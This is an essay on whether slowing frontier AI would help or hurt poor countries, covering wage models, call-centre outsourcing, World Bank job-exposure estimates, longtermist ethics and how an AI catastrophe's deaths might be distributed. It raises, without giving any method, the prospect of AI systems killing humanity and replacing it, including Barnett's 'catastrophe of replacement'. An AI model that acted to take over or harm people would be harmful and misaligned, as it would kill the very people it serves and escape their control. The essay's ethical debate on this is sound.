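Unskilled workers receive the share 1 − α of output. An invention that lets capital take over some of their tasks raises α. Output grows, but the workers get a smaller share of it. Their income falls if the amount of capital per worker is below:

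e^(1/(1−α))

(The units are such that the invention starts to pay when there is one unit of capital per worker.)

Suppose there are three units of capital per worker, and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output then grows by 12%, capital owners' income grows by 40%, and wages fall by 7%. A country with nothing to sell but labour loses 7% of its income. With ten units of capital per worker, wages would rise by about 5%, because labour would be so scarce that saving some of it would greatly increase output.

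The 7% wage loss already allows for AI making goods cheaper, because the model measures wages in the goods that people buy.

A government could tax the owners of capital and compensate the workers if both live in its country, but no government can do that for a seamstress in Dhaka when the owners live in California. Korinek and Stiglitz also expect AI companies to tend towards monopoly, which would concentrate profits in a few countries.

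The loss may be temporary, because high profits attract investment. If investors keep adding capital until its return falls back to the old level, capital per worker in the example almost doubles, and wages end up 30% higher than before the invention. But the owners of scarce land or minerals may take the gains instead, and so may skilled workers. In the extreme case, machines do everything that unskilled workers can do, at ever lower cost, and wages fall below what it costs to stay alive.

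### A phone call in Manila

Suppose an American bank pays a company in Manila $10 for an hour of a call-centre agent's time. The agent takes eight calls an hour, so each call costs the bank $1.25. The agent earns $4 of the $10, and the other $6 covers the building, the managers and the company's profit.

An AI system that costs $3 a call doesn't threaten the agent's job. If the price falls to $1, the company can charge at most $8 an hour for the agent's work. If its other costs stay at $6 an hour, that leaves $2 for the agent. At 75 cents a call, nothing is left. The job will probably disappear somewhat before the price falls that far, when the agent can earn more doing something else.

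Once the bank switches to AI at 75 cents a call, it saves 50 cents on each one. The AI company receives the 75 cents, and the Philippines loses the whole $1.25, including 50 cents of the agent's pay. Filipino consumers gain almost nothing, because the callers are American. If the calls came from Filipino farmers asking about crop diseases, the savings would stay in the country. Whether cheaper AI helps or hurts a poor country therefore depends on whether the country buys or sells the tasks that AI takes over.

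AI may also make the agent more productive. If an AI assistant let the agent handle 16 calls an hour, each call would cost about 63 cents, and the agent could compete with AI at 75 cents a call. The company would then need only half as many agents, unless lower prices doubled the number of calls. Real gains have been smaller so far: Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised customer-support workers' output by 15%, which would lower the cost of a call only to $1.09.

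### What the World Bank's 4.5% means

The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It also estimates that AI could make a further 16.2% of jobs in developing countries meaningfully more productive, compared with 18.7% in rich ones. If the 4.5% average applies to the roughly three billion workers in developing countries, AI could automate the jobs of about 130 million people.

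To measure exposure, researchers divide an occupation into tasks and judge how well generative AI could do each one. They combine these judgements into a single score, then count how many people in each country work in the occupation. The World Bank uses an index from the International Labour Organization and NASK, a Polish research institute. The index draws on Polish job descriptions, surveys and expert opinion. The Bank treats high scores as a sign that AI may replace workers and medium scores as a sign that it may help them.

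The results depend on how exposed an occupation must be to count. The World Bank counts only about the most exposed quarter of occupations, and says that counting the top half would give much larger totals, similar to those of other studies. The finding that poor countries are less exposed is more reliable than the exact percentages, because far fewer of their people work in offices.

A job with a low exposure score can still be at risk. A seamstress scores low because a chatbot can't sew, but an automated factory abroad could still take her customers. The scores also reflect only what AI can do now. In the World Bank's moderate scenario, a quarter of employment in low- and middle-income countries is exposed by 2035. In a scenario where AI learns manual work quickly, more than half is exposed. Both scenarios assume a rate of AI progress, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts.

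The same scores can also make the gains look too certain. A job counts as open to a productivity gain if AI could help with its tasks, even if the worker has no suitable phone or no use for the extra output.

### Hiring, outsourcing and robots so far

Some of the best evidence comes from job advertisements by about 196,000 firms in South Asia. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, advertisements fell by about 1.6% more at firms with high exposure to AI than at firms with low exposure. The fall was larger at branches of foreign multinationals than at local firms. Monthly advertisements for the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace fell by about 20%. In India, beginners were affected most.

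That is a serious loss for graduates looking for their first job, but fewer job advertisements don't necessarily mean fewer people in work. A comparison of 84 economies found a strong effect on advertisements in rich countries and no statistically significant effect elsewhere. But in the United States, research cited by the World Bank found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most open to automation fell by 13% between late 2022 and 2025.

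Jobs going to developing countries through one large freelance website fell by 39% in 2025, especially in work that AI can easily do. This is the most alarming figure on outsourcing, but contracted outsourcing may decline more slowly. A client can drop a freelancer overnight, whereas a bank has a contract with its call centre and may have to rebuild its systems before leaving. Other studies find that AI has no measurable effect on outsourcing, or suggest that it increases outsourcing by making foreign workers more productive.

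Total employment in the industry was still growing in the mid-2020s. The Philippine association's count rose from 1.7 million at the end of 2023 to 1.82 million a year later. India's technology industry employed about 5.8 million people in early 2025, after adding about 126,000 in a year. But its largest company, Tata Consultancy Services, announced about 12,000 job cuts that July. These totals are too old to show the effects of the much more capable systems of 2026.

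Even a collapse of these industries would directly affect few of the poorest people. India's technology workers, for example, are about 1% of its workforce. The indirect loss could be much larger, because these industries contribute far more to growth than to employment. In Kenya, finance, technology and professional services provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. Before generative AI, Rodrik already doubted that such services could replace factories as a route out of poverty, because they need skills that most poor workers lack.

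The evidence on robots is also mixed. Marius Faber found that robots in American factories reduced employment in Mexico between 1990 and 2015, particularly among less-educated machine operators. But Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb found that Spanish companies that adopted robots later imported more from lower-income countries, perhaps because the robots helped them grow. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, then announced in 2019 that it would close both and use some of the technology at its suppliers in Asia. It is reasonable to fear that factories will return to rich countries on a large scale, but this is not yet an established trend.

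AI has also created export work. Goods used to build or run AI, such as chips and data-centre equipment, grew from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to almost 17% by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supply roughly a third of these exports by value, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. A slowdown that reduced spending on data centres would put some workers in these countries out of a job. None of the five is a low-income country, though, and a country as poor as Niger can't easily start making chips.

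### What a slower pace would change

The model of capital and labour shows why speed might matter. Suppose again that α rises from 0.4 to 0.5, while capital per worker grows by 1.5% a year. If the change takes ten years, wages hardly move, because growing capital makes up for the workers' shrinking share. If it takes two years, the world as a whole is richer sooner, but wages fall by almost 6% and take about eight more years to recover. High profits could speed up investment and shorten the recovery, but people living close to subsistence can't easily wait for it.

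The speed of AI progress also affects which factories companies build. Suppose a clothing factory in Ethiopia costs $10 million and earns $1.5 million a year, so it needs almost seven years to recover its cost. An investor who expects robots to undercut the factory in five years won't build it, but one who expects that to take ten years might. Its workers would then gain wages and experience that could help them move to other industries.

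Governments could use extra time to retrain workers, collect taxes from new industries and develop exports that AI can't easily replace. But South Korea took decades to move from rice farming to advanced manufacturing. In Gould and Bostock's model, a 60-day wait between frontier models causes a 126-day delay, which would make almost no difference. Many governments would not use even a ten-year delay well, but it could make a difference for those that did.

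Slowing frontier AI would also slow some kinds of automation more than others. Companies can already buy systems that answer calls and write code, so call centres would keep losing work as these systems became cheaper and more firms adopted them. The World Bank's scenarios suggest that the speed of adoption will matter more than technical progress. By 2035, fast progress would raise exposure in developing countries about fourfold, but fast adoption would raise their use of AI almost twentyfold. A slowdown would protect factory workers more than call-centre workers, because building robots that can sew or assemble goods cheaply still requires considerable technical progress.

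The same delay would make poor consumers wait for cheaper goods and services. A farmer in Malawi who sells nothing to foreign companies has no export job to lose, and might gain from cheaper medicine, fertiliser or advice. The World Bank thinks AI is probably already raising real incomes by making services such as tutoring cheaper or better, but says that nobody has measured the full effect. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s much less in developing countries (from 4.1% to 4.9% a year) than in advanced economies (from 1.2% to 3.6%). This estimate counts the gains from doing existing tasks more efficiently but leaves out lost export orders, so it doesn't rule out the losses in Korinek and Stiglitz's model.

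The evidence that AI reduces hiring is stronger than the evidence that it lowers prices, but the drop in hiring so far is small and mainly affects educated workers. The case that AI threatens factory work rests mostly on theory and a few studies of older robots. Together, this evidence moderately supports the view that very rapid automation could hurt countries that depend on exporting labour, but only weakly supports slowing AI to help the poorest. Many of the poorest people don't yet have export jobs, but they would lose the chance of their children getting one. Whether cheaper goods would make up for that depends on how much AI lowers the price of what they buy.

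## Does the risk to future people outweigh the cost of delay?

If AI killed everyone alive, it would also prevent all later generations from existing. Longtermists think this second loss would far outweigh even hundreds of millions of deaths from delay. Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument, though his later work on AI timing counts only people alive today.

### Ten million years of waiting

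*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with an argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, it would hold 10^23 people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

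Bostrom then argues that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay loses only a sliver of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction loses all of it. In simplified form, suppose the future lasts T years and each year is equally valuable. A delay of D years loses D of them, and lowering the risk of extinction by p gains p × T years on average. The delay is worth it if:

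D < p · T

If the future would last a billion years and a delay reduces existential risk by one percentage point, a delay of up to ten million years is worth it. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years".

According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use the phrase for what extinction would lose, although Bostrom meant what delay loses.

The same paper reaches a different conclusion for people who hold a person-affecting view, which counts only existing people. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person alive, which Bostrom considered a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. People who hold this view have to weigh that danger against the danger of dying of old age, and should care more about speed, because only new technology could keep existing people alive for long. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published 23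 years later, quantifies this idea. The two papers give different advice mainly because they differ on whose lives to count.

### Making happy people

One way to resist the longtermist argument is to deny that there is any reason to create happy people. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that we should make people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. If he is right, it is no loss for 10^23 people never to exist. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises longtermism on other grounds but thinks this objection may succeed however many future people there could be.

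Narveson's view is harder to state consistently than it looks. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If adding a child makes the world neither better nor worse, having no child is exactly as good as either of the other options. Those two options must then be equally good, but the better life is clearly better for the child and no worse for anyone else. The philosopher John Broome made this difficulty well known. A defender can reply that options with the child can't be ranked against the option without, but most large policies change who is born, so they would then be hard to rank.

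Longtermists also argue that someone who gives the impersonal view only a 1% chance of being right could multiply the ten million years by 1% and still accept a wait of 100,000 years. This method almost always favors the theory with the biggest numbers, which is a good reason to distrust it.

Advocates of speed can't rely on a strict person-affecting view if they also appeal to future patients, such as children not yet born. A slowdown would change when people meet and conceive, and therefore which children exist. So on the strict view, the deaths of those children don't count against delay.

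It seems more sensible to count harm to anyone who will exist, but to see no loss when people never come into existence. That position would suit the delay argument well, because it counts the children who die waiting for a cure but not the generations that extinction would prevent. But because it counts only harms, it also has the ugly implication that preventing every later child's death is a point in favour of extinction.

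### How large a future?

Bostrom's arithmetic assumes that humanity will last an extremely long time if it survives the present danger. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad instead supposes that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. If each century of human life has value v, the expected value of the future is:

v · (1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, which is close to several published estimates, the expected value of the future equals only four centuries of human existence. Reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth ten years of human existence, because humanity would probably die out fairly soon anyway. By Bostrom's reasoning, the same reduction would justify a delay of 20 million years. People who think extinction is likely in every century therefore have less reason to value preventing it in this one.

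The answer changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, the same reduction is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the reduction is worth less than half a century.

Thorstad sees little evidence that the danger will soon pass, since more powerful technology could bring greater dangers. He doubts that the risk would fall enough if humanity became wiser or if richer societies spent more on safety. He doesn't assess whether AI itself could end the dangerous period, because that would require a long discussion. This omission matters a great deal because, if a well-behaved superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, making its launch safe could be worth almost as much as longtermists say.

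Other dangers to humanity are a reason not to wait forever. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, if those dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, the best time for humanity to launch AGI is when the risk from AI is about 1%. If they carry a risk of 20% per century (about 0.2% a year), the best time is when the risk from AI is about 2%.

Thorstad also doubts that the future will contain so many people. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries and many poorer ones. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at an average of 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Birth rates could recover, and nobody can forecast them well over centuries, but the projection is a useful lower estimate.

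The table shows how much these assumptions matter. It lists how much a 126-day delay must lower the risk of extinction to make up for the 21.7 million deaths that occur during it, assuming superintelligence would have given each of those people 40 more years of life.

| Assumption about the future | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 0.26 |
| Another 30 billion people live for 80 years each | 0.03 |
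| Population stays constant, with a 20% risk every century | 0.02 |
| The same, but the risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries | 0.0001 |
| Population stays constant for a billion years | 0.00000001 |

Even if the future is small, as the second and third rows assume, a slowdown is eight to twelve times easier to justify than when only the living are counted. The difference would be smaller if treatment gave people another 1,400 years, because people alive today would then live through many of that future's centuries.

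In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends the standard longtermist argument, in which the future might hold as many as 10^52 people. Longtermists don't need to be confident about such a future, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will last a billion years makes a one-percentage-point reduction in risk worth 10,000 years of delay. Thorstad's models don't refute this, but they make the case depend on a small chance of an enormous future, and many people reasonably hesitate to rely on such chances when deciding what happens to patients who are dying now.

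### Should existing people come first?

Some critics accept that future lives matter but think existing people have a stronger claim. The less it costs to save future lives, the stronger that claim must be to outweigh them. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that early work on detecting dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents for each life it could be expected to save. Even someone who strongly favours existing people would find it hard to refuse to fund such work at that price.

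Thorstad thinks such bargains often come from faulty arithmetic. In the most favourable version of one well-known estimate, spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe would cost between 13 cents and $5 for each year of life gained. If the risk of extinction from all causes is 20% every century, and the spending lowers the risk only in the present century, Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health programmes gain a year of life for about $100, so on these figures a donor should help today's poor even if the donor gives them no special priority.

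Other critics argue that no number of weak claims can outweigh a strong one. A man dying of cancer has a strong claim to a cure. Each future person has only a weak claim to a reduction in extinction risk, because lowering the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point raises that person's chance of existing by only the same amount. Longtermists reply that this reasoning would also count against road safety measures, which give each person only a slightly better chance of survival but save many lives. The comparison is imperfect because road users already exist.

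Thorstad also mentions the view that duties to repair past injustice come before duties to the far future. A country that grew rich through slavery or colonial rule may well owe something to poor people now. But developing AI faster could expose those same people to an AI catastrophe, so this duty doesn't clearly favour speed.

### Barnett and the AI successors

Matthew Barnett's objection applies specifically to AI. If an asteroid killed everyone, intelligent life might never return to Earth, whereas an AI that killed everyone would presumably still exist and might build a civilisation and settle the stars. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for everyone alive, but the vast future in Bostrom's argument might still come about with different inhabitants.

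Utilitarians count well-being wherever it occurs, so they have no basic reason to prefer happy humans to equally happy AI systems. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay isn't straightforwardly utilitarian, because it seems to rely on a preference for the human species. He thinks that without that preference, the choice is mainly between the living people AI might kill and those it might save.

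Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. He is right about both if we count only people alive today. One year of delay could lead to at most 63 million deaths, while cutting the risk by ten points would prevent an expected 830 million. Ten years could lead to 630 million deaths, while cutting the risk by one point would prevent only an expected 83 million.

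Barnett's second conclusion becomes doubtful if later generations count. Under the table's assumptions, with 30 billion future people, the one-point reduction in risk saves about 27 billion years of life, while the ten-year delay loses about 25 billion. Barnett therefore needs his argument about AI successors even if the future population is fairly small.

David Denkenberger replied to Barnett that an AI future would be extremely unlikely to have exactly the same value as a human one, and that with so many lives at stake, even a tiny difference would matter enormously. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover now might only postpone it, and only briefly by astronomical standards. Denkenberger pointed out that even a 1% chance of humans keeping control permanently would leave the stakes astronomical. He is right, but this doesn't establish which future would be better.

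Other readers doubted that AI would go on to create anything valuable. Toby Tremlett suggested that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI could maintain itself. The power stations would then fail, and the AI would stop too. Dylan Richardson thought AI minds might be very unlike ours, perhaps with only brief flashes of experience or bursts of agony. Some people think AI systems would have no experiences. Barnett sees no reason why only biological minds could have moral value, but nobody knows whether the AI that replaced us would be conscious or, if it were, whether it would be happy.

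Barnett's objection shows that humanity's survival and the amount of well-being in the universe are separate concerns. But it is much weaker as a reason for utilitarians to worry less about human extinction, because it works only if an AI that has killed eight billion people goes on to produce good lives.

Barnett also argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, since experts disagree even about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty. Extinction is an exception, because its effects don't fade. But it is hard to know whether a year of delay would permanently lower the risk of extinction, and he is right to ask for evidence that it would.

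### The worst-off of all time

If average income grows by 2% a year, people will be about seven times as rich in a century, so giving priority to the worst-off seems at first to favour people alive today. Suppose a poor woman today has a well-being score of 16 and a future person has a score of 100. A prioritarian who uses square-root weighting would count a small gain for her 2.5 times as much as the same gain for the future person, and one who uses logarithmic weighting would count it about six times as much. A factor of six hardly matters if future people outnumber the living by billions to one, but it matters a great deal if only 30 billion more people will be born.

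These weights apply to people who will exist either way, but extinction would prevent future people from existing. It makes more sense to say that people who never exist are not badly off and have no complaint than to give them a score of zero. A score of zero would place them among the worst-off of all, and a couple might then owe more to a child they never conceive than to a starving neighbour. Someone who cares only about the complaints of the worst-off therefore has little reason to prevent extinction for the sake of later generations, but a strong reason to prevent it for the sake of children alive now in Malawi.

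A future of lasting misery is different, because the people in it would exist. Suppose a dictator used AI to keep billions of people in misery under a regime nobody could ever overthrow. These people could be worse off than anyone alive today. If their score were 1, square-root weighting would count a small gain for one of them four times as much as the same gain for the poor woman, and logarithmic weighting would count it 16 times as much. AI systems might also be among the victims, if they can suffer.

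A strict person-affecting view would ignore future people if they would not otherwise have existed, which is a good reason to doubt that view. A prioritarian who counts them may fear lasting misery even more than extinction. That fear can count for or against a slowdown. Waiting could give governments time to create safeguards, but Barnett warns that caution on this scale usually requires coercion, and a government with enough power to enforce a very long ban might abuse it.

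### Caution without future people

Even someone who gives future people no weight has reason to be cautious, because an AI catastrophe could kill everyone alive. For such a person, a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk is worth a delay of up to 16 months if superintelligence could have prevented every death in the meantime, and about 13 years if it could have prevented only a tenth of them.

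Counting future people mainly strengthens the case for longer waits. In Bostrom's timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people alive today is nine to twenty years, depending on the death rate. For humanity as a whole, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers, the best wait is almost 40 years.

Some people argue for a very long wait without appealing to future generations. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky says he once wanted to build AI as quickly as possible and still hopes for its benefits. But he now expects a rush to superintelligence to kill everyone, leaving no one to benefit. He also denies that the only options are gambling now and never having superintelligence, since humanity could take the time to build it properly.

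Barnett disagrees because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly lower the risk. He argues that planes, cars and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that appeared, and he expects AI to improve in the same way. This is a good argument about failures that people survive, such as plane crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI that had killed everyone.

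## Would an AI catastrophe fall hardest on today's worst-off?

Human extinction and a smaller AI catastrophe may differ in whom they hurt most. If AI killed everyone, rich and poor would die alike, though some would lose more than others. A smaller catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a war, would leave survivors, and more of them might live in rich countries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes between the two, because evidence that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't show that it could cause extinction.

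### Years, welfare and childhoods

The simplest way to compare what people would lose in an extinction is to count the years each would otherwise have lived. A breakdown by age suggests that Africans have more years left on average than Europeans, although Bostrom thinks the youth of poor countries narrows the gap with rich countries but doesn't close it.

The figures are rough and assume that today's death rates continue.

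| Age | Share of Africans | Average years left | Share of Europeans | Average years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 40% | 62 | 15% | 72 |
| 15 to 24 | 19% | 51 | 11% | 60 |
| 25 to 64 | 37% | 34 | 53% | 36 |
| 65 and over | 4% | 10 | 21% | 12 |

At any given age, Europeans can expect to live longer than Africans. But so many Africans are children that the average African has about 47 years left, compared with about 39 for the average European. Bostrom's claim holds up better for some pairs of countries. Life expectancy at birth in Nigeria is only about 55 years, and the average Nigerian has about 42 years left, roughly the same as the average American.

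Counting welfare instead of years can change the answer. Suppose the African rates life at 4 out of 10 and the European at 7, roughly the averages in the poorest and richest countries. Multiplying by the years left gives 188 for the African and 273 for the European, so the European loses about 45% more. This calculation treats a score of zero as no better than being dead and assumes that Africa stays poor. If economic growth raised the African's average score over those 47 years to 6, the African would lose slightly more than the European.

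If deaths before adulthood are the worst deaths, extinction would be far worse for Africa than for Europe. Almost half of Africans are under 18, compared with fewer than one in five Europeans.

People who are already dying would not be the hardest hit by extinction on any of these measures. Someone with a year to live would lose one year, unless AI was about to cure them. So extinction would take the most years from many of the poorest people and the fewest from those in the worst health.

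### COVID-19 by age and income

COVID-19 is the best-measured recent comparison for catastrophes that leave survivors. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that 22.1 million more people died between 2020 and 2023 than would normally have died. Middle-income countries had almost three-quarters of these excess deaths, high-income countries about 24% and low-income countries 4%. High-income countries have roughly a sixth of the world's people and low-income countries about 8%, so the poorest countries had the fewest excess deaths per person.

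Their youth explains much of this. *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults* (Wong, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reports that the yearly excess death rate among people aged 60 and over in 2020 and 2021 was 308 per 100,000 in high-income countries, 752 in low-income countries and 1,039 in lower-middle-income countries. But this age group makes up about 24% of the population in high-income countries and 5% in low-income countries. Its excess deaths therefore came to about 74 a year per 100,000 people of all ages in high-income countries and 38 in low-income countries.

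The figures for the poorest countries are weak. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (*The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022) had monthly national death counts from only six of the 47 countries in WHO's African region. For most of the others, they had to predict deaths from data such as reported cases, temperature and rates of heart disease. The true toll in Africa could be well above or below the estimate.

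Excess death rates also didn't rise or fall steadily with income. In *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, the highest rate in 2020 and 2021 was in central and eastern Europe and central Asia, at about 270 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year. Latin America and the Caribbean came second at 199, and the high-income region had 90. The places that fared worst had older populations than Africa and weaker health care than the richest countries.

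An engineered virus might not spare the young, as COVID-19 largely did. *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates* (Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues, 2020) used age, sex and existing illness to predict that COVID-19 would kill 0.11% of infected people in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. It called the predictions for poorer regions lower bounds, because the underlying fatality rates came from countries with advanced health systems. If a virus were equally dangerous at every age, Africa would lose its main protection, its young population, and would still have weaker hospitals.

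The 1918 influenza was closer to that case, since it killed many young adults. Msemburi and colleagues cite an estimate that it killed about 1% of the world's population, equivalent to 75 million people in 2020. In 2006, Christopher Murray and colleagues used death records from 1918 to 1920 to estimate who would die if a similar virus struck the modern world. They found that mortality had varied more than thirtyfold between countries and that income explained much of the difference. They estimated that 96% of the deaths would occur in the developing world, which had roughly five-sixths of the world's people. On those figures, someone in a developing country would be more than four times as likely to die as someone in a rich one. Antibiotics and vaccines have changed medicine since 1918, but poor countries still have less access to both.

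A virus like that would also take more years of life from each victim than COVID-19 did. According to Gavi's *Global health progress has stagnated, putting countless lives at risk, WHO warns*, the pandemic's 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 took 336.8 million years of life, or about 23 years each. If a virus killed people of all ages at the same rate, each death in Africa would mean about 47 lost years of life.

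### Why the poor recover more slowly

Even where COVID-19 killed fewer people, it made many poorer. The World Bank estimated that about 70 million more people were in extreme poverty in 2020 than the year before, and that the poorest 40% of the world's people lost twice as large a share of their income as the richest 20%. A street trader with no savings who can't work for a month has to eat less or sell the cart. Governments in rich countries paid wages while businesses were shut, but fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries has any form of social protection, such as a pension or sickness pay, compared with more than eight in ten in high-income countries, according to the International Labour Organization.

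Health systems in poor countries also have less to fall back on than they did in 2020. Health Policy Watch's *Zero for 52* (2026) reports WHO's estimate that aid for health was 30 to 40% lower in 2025 than in 2023. In a WHO survey of 108 low- and lower-middle-income countries, 63% said health workers had lost their jobs or part of their pay because of the cuts. A catastrophe that also hit the donor countries could reduce this aid much further when clinics most needed it.

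### Dear food

AI could also disrupt the food supply, for example by helping to start a war or by disabling ports and payment systems. If food prices rose by half, a family that spends 50% of its income on food would need 75% to buy the same meals, while a family that spends 10% would need 15%.

The food price shock of 2007 and 2008 seemed to confirm that the poor suffer most. Wheat and maize rose to about three times their early 2005 prices, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that the number of undernourished people rose by 75 million in 2007, according to *Food security*. A widely quoted estimate that higher prices had pushed 100 million people into poverty came from household surveys in just nine countries, according to *Estimation of undernutrition and mean calorie intake in Africa*.

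Later evidence suggests that higher food prices can reduce poverty, because many poor people sell food or work for farmers who do. Headey and Hirvonen (2023), in *Higher food prices can reduce poverty and stimulate growth in food production*, studied 33 middle-income countries from 2000 to 2019. In the least urban countries, when food prices rose by five percentage points more than other prices, the share of people in poverty fell by 1.25 percentage points within the year. Poverty probably fell because farmers respond to high prices by growing more and hiring more workers, which raises wages. Higher food prices had no clear effect on poverty in countries where about 70% of people lived in towns. *Reversing Years for Global Food Security* similarly reports that the price shock helped rural households and hurt urban ones in 18 sub-Saharan countries.

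A fall in the poverty rate can hide harm to young children. In another 2023 study, Derek Headey and Marie Ruel found that a 5% rise in the real price of food was associated with a 9% higher risk of wasting (dangerous thinness) among young children. Children from poor rural families without land were among the worst affected.

Also, high prices help farmers only if they have a harvest to sell and a road to market. In 2008 the fields were intact, ships were sailing and governments could send food aid. A catastrophe that ruined fields, halted shipping or cut off food aid would hurt many of the farmers who gained then.

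### Famine after a nuclear war

In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues modelled how a nuclear war could make harvests fail. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the Earth for about a decade. In their largest scenario, a war involving the United States, Russia and several other powers kills 360 million people directly, and more than five billion others have no food by the end of the second year. The targets are mostly in rich countries, Russia and China, but famine kills almost 15 times as many people as the bombs, including people in countries that took no part in the war.

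The cooling would damage farming most in the north, where many rich countries lie. In one scenario for a war between India and Pakistan, the food available two years later falls by 62% in the United States and 83% in Russia, but by only 2% in India, leaving aside the damage from the bombs. But Americans could limit their loss to 33% by eating half of the grain they now feed to animals. People who already live mainly on grain have little scope to do the same.

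These results assume that countries stop trading food, which would be especially dangerous for the many countries in Africa and the Middle East that rely on imports. *Nuclear war nuclear winter and the food system* objects that continued trade and rapid adaptation might prevent many or even all of the famine deaths. Another modelling team expects less soot and a milder famine, according to *Extinction of the human species*.

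If trade continued, fewer people would die in total, but the poor might make up a larger share of the dead, because a country like Japan could outbid one like Niger for Australian wheat. Without trade, a country's survival would depend on its climate and farmland, and some poor tropical countries would do better than rich northern ones.

### When the computers stop

Subsistence farmers would be safer than most people if AI disabled power grids or banks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying surgeries, mostly in richer countries. A family in rural Malawi that cooks over wood and eats its own maize would hardly have been affected. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that failures could spread further if essential institutions come to depend on the same AI models. Rich countries are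 adopting AI fastest, so they would be more exposed at first.

But few poor people live entirely outside the modern economy. They buy fertiliser and medicine, receive money from relatives abroad and increasingly pay by phone. In early 2023 Nigeria withdrew its old banknotes before issuing enough new ones. Electronic payments often failed under the extra load, and many people struggled to buy food. A bank failure that lasted months would do far more damage.

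An AI catastrophe would endanger gravely ill people everywhere. Someone on dialysis in Lyon needs power and sterile supplies several times a week. About 40.8 million people live with HIV, 65% of them in WHO's African region, and most of those on treatment take daily drugs made in other countries. If the supply stopped, many of them would die within a few years.

### No direct study

Nobody appears to have estimated how the deaths from an AI catastrophe would divide between rich and poor countries, though some papers address related questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how severe various AI risks are and how likely they are to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue that discussions of very capable AI often treat its social impact as the same for everyone. They describe good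 and bad futures for Latin America, Africa and South Asia, but don't estimate deaths. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that countries such as India and Singapore could help to govern catastrophic AI risks.

The answer therefore rests on analogy. Judging by these analogies, the poor would probably suffer most in a pandemic that killed people of all ages, or in a long breakdown of trade. It is much less clear whether they would suffer most in a nuclear war, and a short digital failure would probably hurt rich countries more.

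### Priority for the poor in both directions

A poor country can have more reason for caution than a rich one even if everyone's life counts equally. Suppose that launching a powerful AI will lead either to a catastrophe that kills a share s of a country's people or to a success that gives everyone there g more years. If people have 40 years left on average, and survivors of the catastrophe live as long as they would have anyway, the launch raises life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below:

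g / (g + 40 · s)

If success brings 20 more years of life and a catastrophe would kill 10% of people in a rich country, the limit on the chance of catastrophe there is 83%. If the same catastrophe would kill 25% of people in a poor country, its limit is 67%. If success would also bring the poor country only five more years, because treatments arrive late or reach few people, its limit falls to 33%. These numbers are invented, and the limits mark only where life expectancy stops rising, but they show how greater danger and smaller benefits both lower the limit.

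Giving priority to the worst-off can favour either caution or haste, because it applies to their losses as well as their gains. Suppose the poor are 30% of the people who would die because of a delay and 60% of those a catastrophe would kill. Counting each poor person's death twice makes the delay 30% worse and the catastrophe 60% worse. The reduction in risk needed to justify a slowdown is then about a fifth smaller than if all deaths counted equally.

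If the two shares are swapped, the same weighting favours speed, and the slowdown has to lower the risk by about 23% more. The shares could be swapped in this way if AI's first big successes were malaria vaccines and safer births, and if the most likely catastrophe were a digital failure in rich countries.

If AI killed everyone, about one in ten of the dead would be people living on less than $3 a day, because that is their share of the population. Giving them priority therefore favours caution if they would be fewer than one in ten of the people faster AI would save. They suffer more than their share of preventable deaths, but many of those deaths happen because existing remedies don't reach them, and new ones might not either.

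## What do people in poorer countries want, and does their consent matter?

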